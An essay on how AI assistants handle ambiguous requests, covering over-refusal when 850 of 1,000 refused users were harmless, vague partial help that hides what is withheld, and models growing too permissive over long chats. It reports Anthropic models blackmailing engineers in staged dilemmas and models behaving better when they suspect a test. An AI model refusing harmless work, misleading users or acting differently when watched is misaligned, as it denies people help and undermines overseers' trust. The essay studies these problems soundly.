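After refusing a request, an assistant seldom gets evidence that the request was harmless. The user leaves, rewords the question or invents a better reason for asking, and the assistant gets no evidence of what they would have done with an answer. The hot stove effect arises from this kind of selective feedback.

The comparison with a lender is limited, however, because a lender who approves a loan finds out whether the borrower repays. An assistant that explains how a lock works usually doesn't find out whether the explanation went to a burglar or a locksmith, since neither reports back. It therefore loses little information by refusing.

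The mechanism matters more where outcomes become known. An agent that handles refunds can learn from delivery records that a claim it approved was honest, but if it rejects a claim and closes the case, nobody may ever check whether that claim was honest.

Developers can repeat the fraud desk's mistake by treating every request their assistant refused as a proven attack. Suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 ambiguous requests, of which only 150 are harmful. Training the next version on all 1,000 refusals as examples of correct behaviour would teach it to refuse people like the 850 who meant no harm.

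### Asking, forgetting and checking

The obvious way to resolve an ambiguous request is to ask a clarifying question, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models rarely do so, even when they recognise the ambiguity. In the simulated conversations described earlier, users volunteered the explanation, so the results show how a model responds to an explanation, but not whether it would have asked for one.

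Telling a model to be careful is a poor substitute for the ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses and have less effect on that ability. A stricter prompt therefore makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds. Some prompts in the study are more specific and tell the model to ask one question only when the answer could change what it is safe to do.

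Even a good question about a user's reasons can't reliably identify dishonest users, because they can give convincing answers too. Suppose that 90% of honest users and 60% of dishonest ones can give a convincing reason. If 5% of the people asking are dishonest, a convincing reason lowers the chance that a particular person is dishonest from 5% to only 3.4%. A question is more useful when the assistant uses the answer to decide what help to give. The marketing student, for example, can learn how brands imitate a celebrity's style without getting instructions for running a fake account.

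Some models also become too permissive once a user has explained a request. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues found that the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 8% after the first reply to 12% by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Longer conversations give a model more chances to produce a harmful reply, but that can't explain why the two models differ so much. Every explanation in the benchmark was true, but a malicious user could have given the same one word for word.

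For distrust held in memory, a developer could let old evidence expire gradually. In the missing-parcel example, one report multiplied the odds of bad faith by six. Suppose the system halves the weight of that report every 90 days, which means taking the square root of the multiplier each time. For a customer who started at 5%, the estimate would change like this if nothing else happened:

| Time since the report | Multiplier | Estimated chance of bad faith |
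|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 6.0 | 24% |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 11% |
| 180 days | 1.6 | 8% |
| 360 days | 1.1 | 6% |

A patient fraudster could wait a year between claims. That may be tolerable for drinks and parcels, and a bank could let evidence expire more slowly. Expiry works only if the system has kept the evidence behind its opinion, because a note containing only the word "dishonest" has no date or source and gives the system nothing to reconsider. Mirsky and colleagues propose that agents keep explicit models of the people they deal with, recording the evidence for each interpretation, along with its uncertainty and history.

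Audits can correct errors that affect everyone. In the example with 1,000 refusals, a reviewer who checked a random sample of 200 and could recognise harmful requests would find about 30. The developer could then estimate that 15% of the refused requests were harmful, with a plausible range of roughly 10% to 21%, and would see that most of the refused users had done nothing wrong.

Mistaken refusals are hard to recognise because a reviewer reading the same ambiguous message has no more information about its purpose than the model had. Where the stakes are low, the developer could answer a small random share of the requests that the model would have refused and see what the users do next. This provides evidence that the developer would not get if the model refused. The method is unsuitable for requests where one mistake could kill people.

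### Limiting help without accusing the user

An assistant can also avoid the question of motive by offering help that is safe whoever is asking. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to ambiguous requests by approach:

| Approach | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the request directly | 22% | 52% |
| Stays on the request but gives only general information | 22% | 58% |
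| Turns it into a safer task and helps fully with that | 54% | 19% |

General answers were no safer than direct ones, because they could still reveal useful mechanisms or weak points. Changing the task looks much safer, but the models chose their own approach and may have changed the task mainly where a safe alternative was easy to find. In a validation sample, the automatic grader also rated harm in ambiguous cases lower than human annotators did, so the true rates of harm may be higher.

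People seem to prefer a softer limit as well. In the study by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, partial help cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's motive made almost no difference, which may be because participants were acting out motives written for them. "Partial help" also meant a deliberately vague reply that sounded cooperative and didn't reveal that the model was holding anything back. Such a reply is polite but misleading, and a user who notices has good reason to trust the assistant less. The assistant could instead say openly what it will and won't cover.

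The wording of open refusals could also improve. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) examined 16 models' replies to 200 harmful requests. Most of the models usually justified a refusal on ethical grounds, which blames the person asking. That may be fair when someone has asked for help with a crime. When a request is ambiguous, a model can avoid accusing someone who may be innocent by citing a general limit on the subject.

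### What developers tell models to assume

The two leading developers' written guidance tends to discourage suspicion. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, told them to assume the best intentions and ask clarifying questions when necessary, according to the list of defaults in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow users' instructions unless they fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a safer partial answer. This approach depends more on what the person asks for than on who the person might be. For the latest revision, from August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention changes on teenagers, false premises and models' own limits, but none on users' intentions.

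Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the faults of an overcautious assistant. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choosing the best response across all of them. Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one person in a million would misuse the answer, but it can help with others even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage with the help.

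The best case for firmness holds even if almost all users are honest. Suppose a million people ask a question about a pathogen, and the answer saves each of them an hour. Together they gain about 114 years. If one of them uses the answer to kill 1,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years, the loss is 40,000 years. So the assistant should refuse all of them, even while believing that 99.9999% are honest.

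The method also lets a model decide whether to help without judging the individual, so it has no grounds for recording a person it refused as a suspect. Later training could still teach the model to confuse refusal with suspicion if developers labelled every refusal as a response to a bad user.

Written guidance doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Uppaal and colleagues showed models the ambiguous requests that they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often recognised that they should have limited their help. The same gap between knowing the right policy and following it could appear in the other direction, with a model that endorses charitable assumptions and still treats people coldly.

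### When developers deceive their models

Developers, like users, lie to language models. They invent employers, emergencies and victims to see what a model will do, as in the fictional dilemmas where Anthropic's models blackmailed engineers. Researchers deliberately train false beliefs into models, as Kumar and colleagues did. The staff who tricked Claudius were testing it with its owners' approval.

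Developers often have good reason to test models with invented scenarios, since they can't safely find out whether a model would sabotage a power station by putting it in charge of one. But if transcripts of such tests enter training, a model could learn that dramatic claims are usually false. Although accurate for the tests, that belief would be dangerous in deployment, where a user who reports an emergency may well be having one. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the test less informative.

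Anthropic's constitution says the company cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against the need for artificial scenarios. The company hopes to find ways for Claude to trust it "when it counts".

*Being honest with AIs* (Lukas Finnveden, 2025) suggests that a developer could reserve a particular string of text for statements it promises are true, and continue to use fiction elsewhere. The model would then have some reason to believe an important message, such as an offer to consider its objections. The developer would have to remove the string from users' messages, or anyone could use it to make a false statement look trustworthy. The developer would also have to keep the promise even when lying would make a better experiment, since a single exposed lie could end up in the next model's training text.

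A reserved string would help a model trust its developer, but it wouldn't help a user who is telling the truth but can't prove it. Developers could protect those users by keeping staged deceptions out of the data from which a model learns what people are like, or by clearly labelling them as tests. They could also include a realistic number of honest people in the tests, because a shop agent that meets only tricksters during testing can get a perfect score by refusing everyone.
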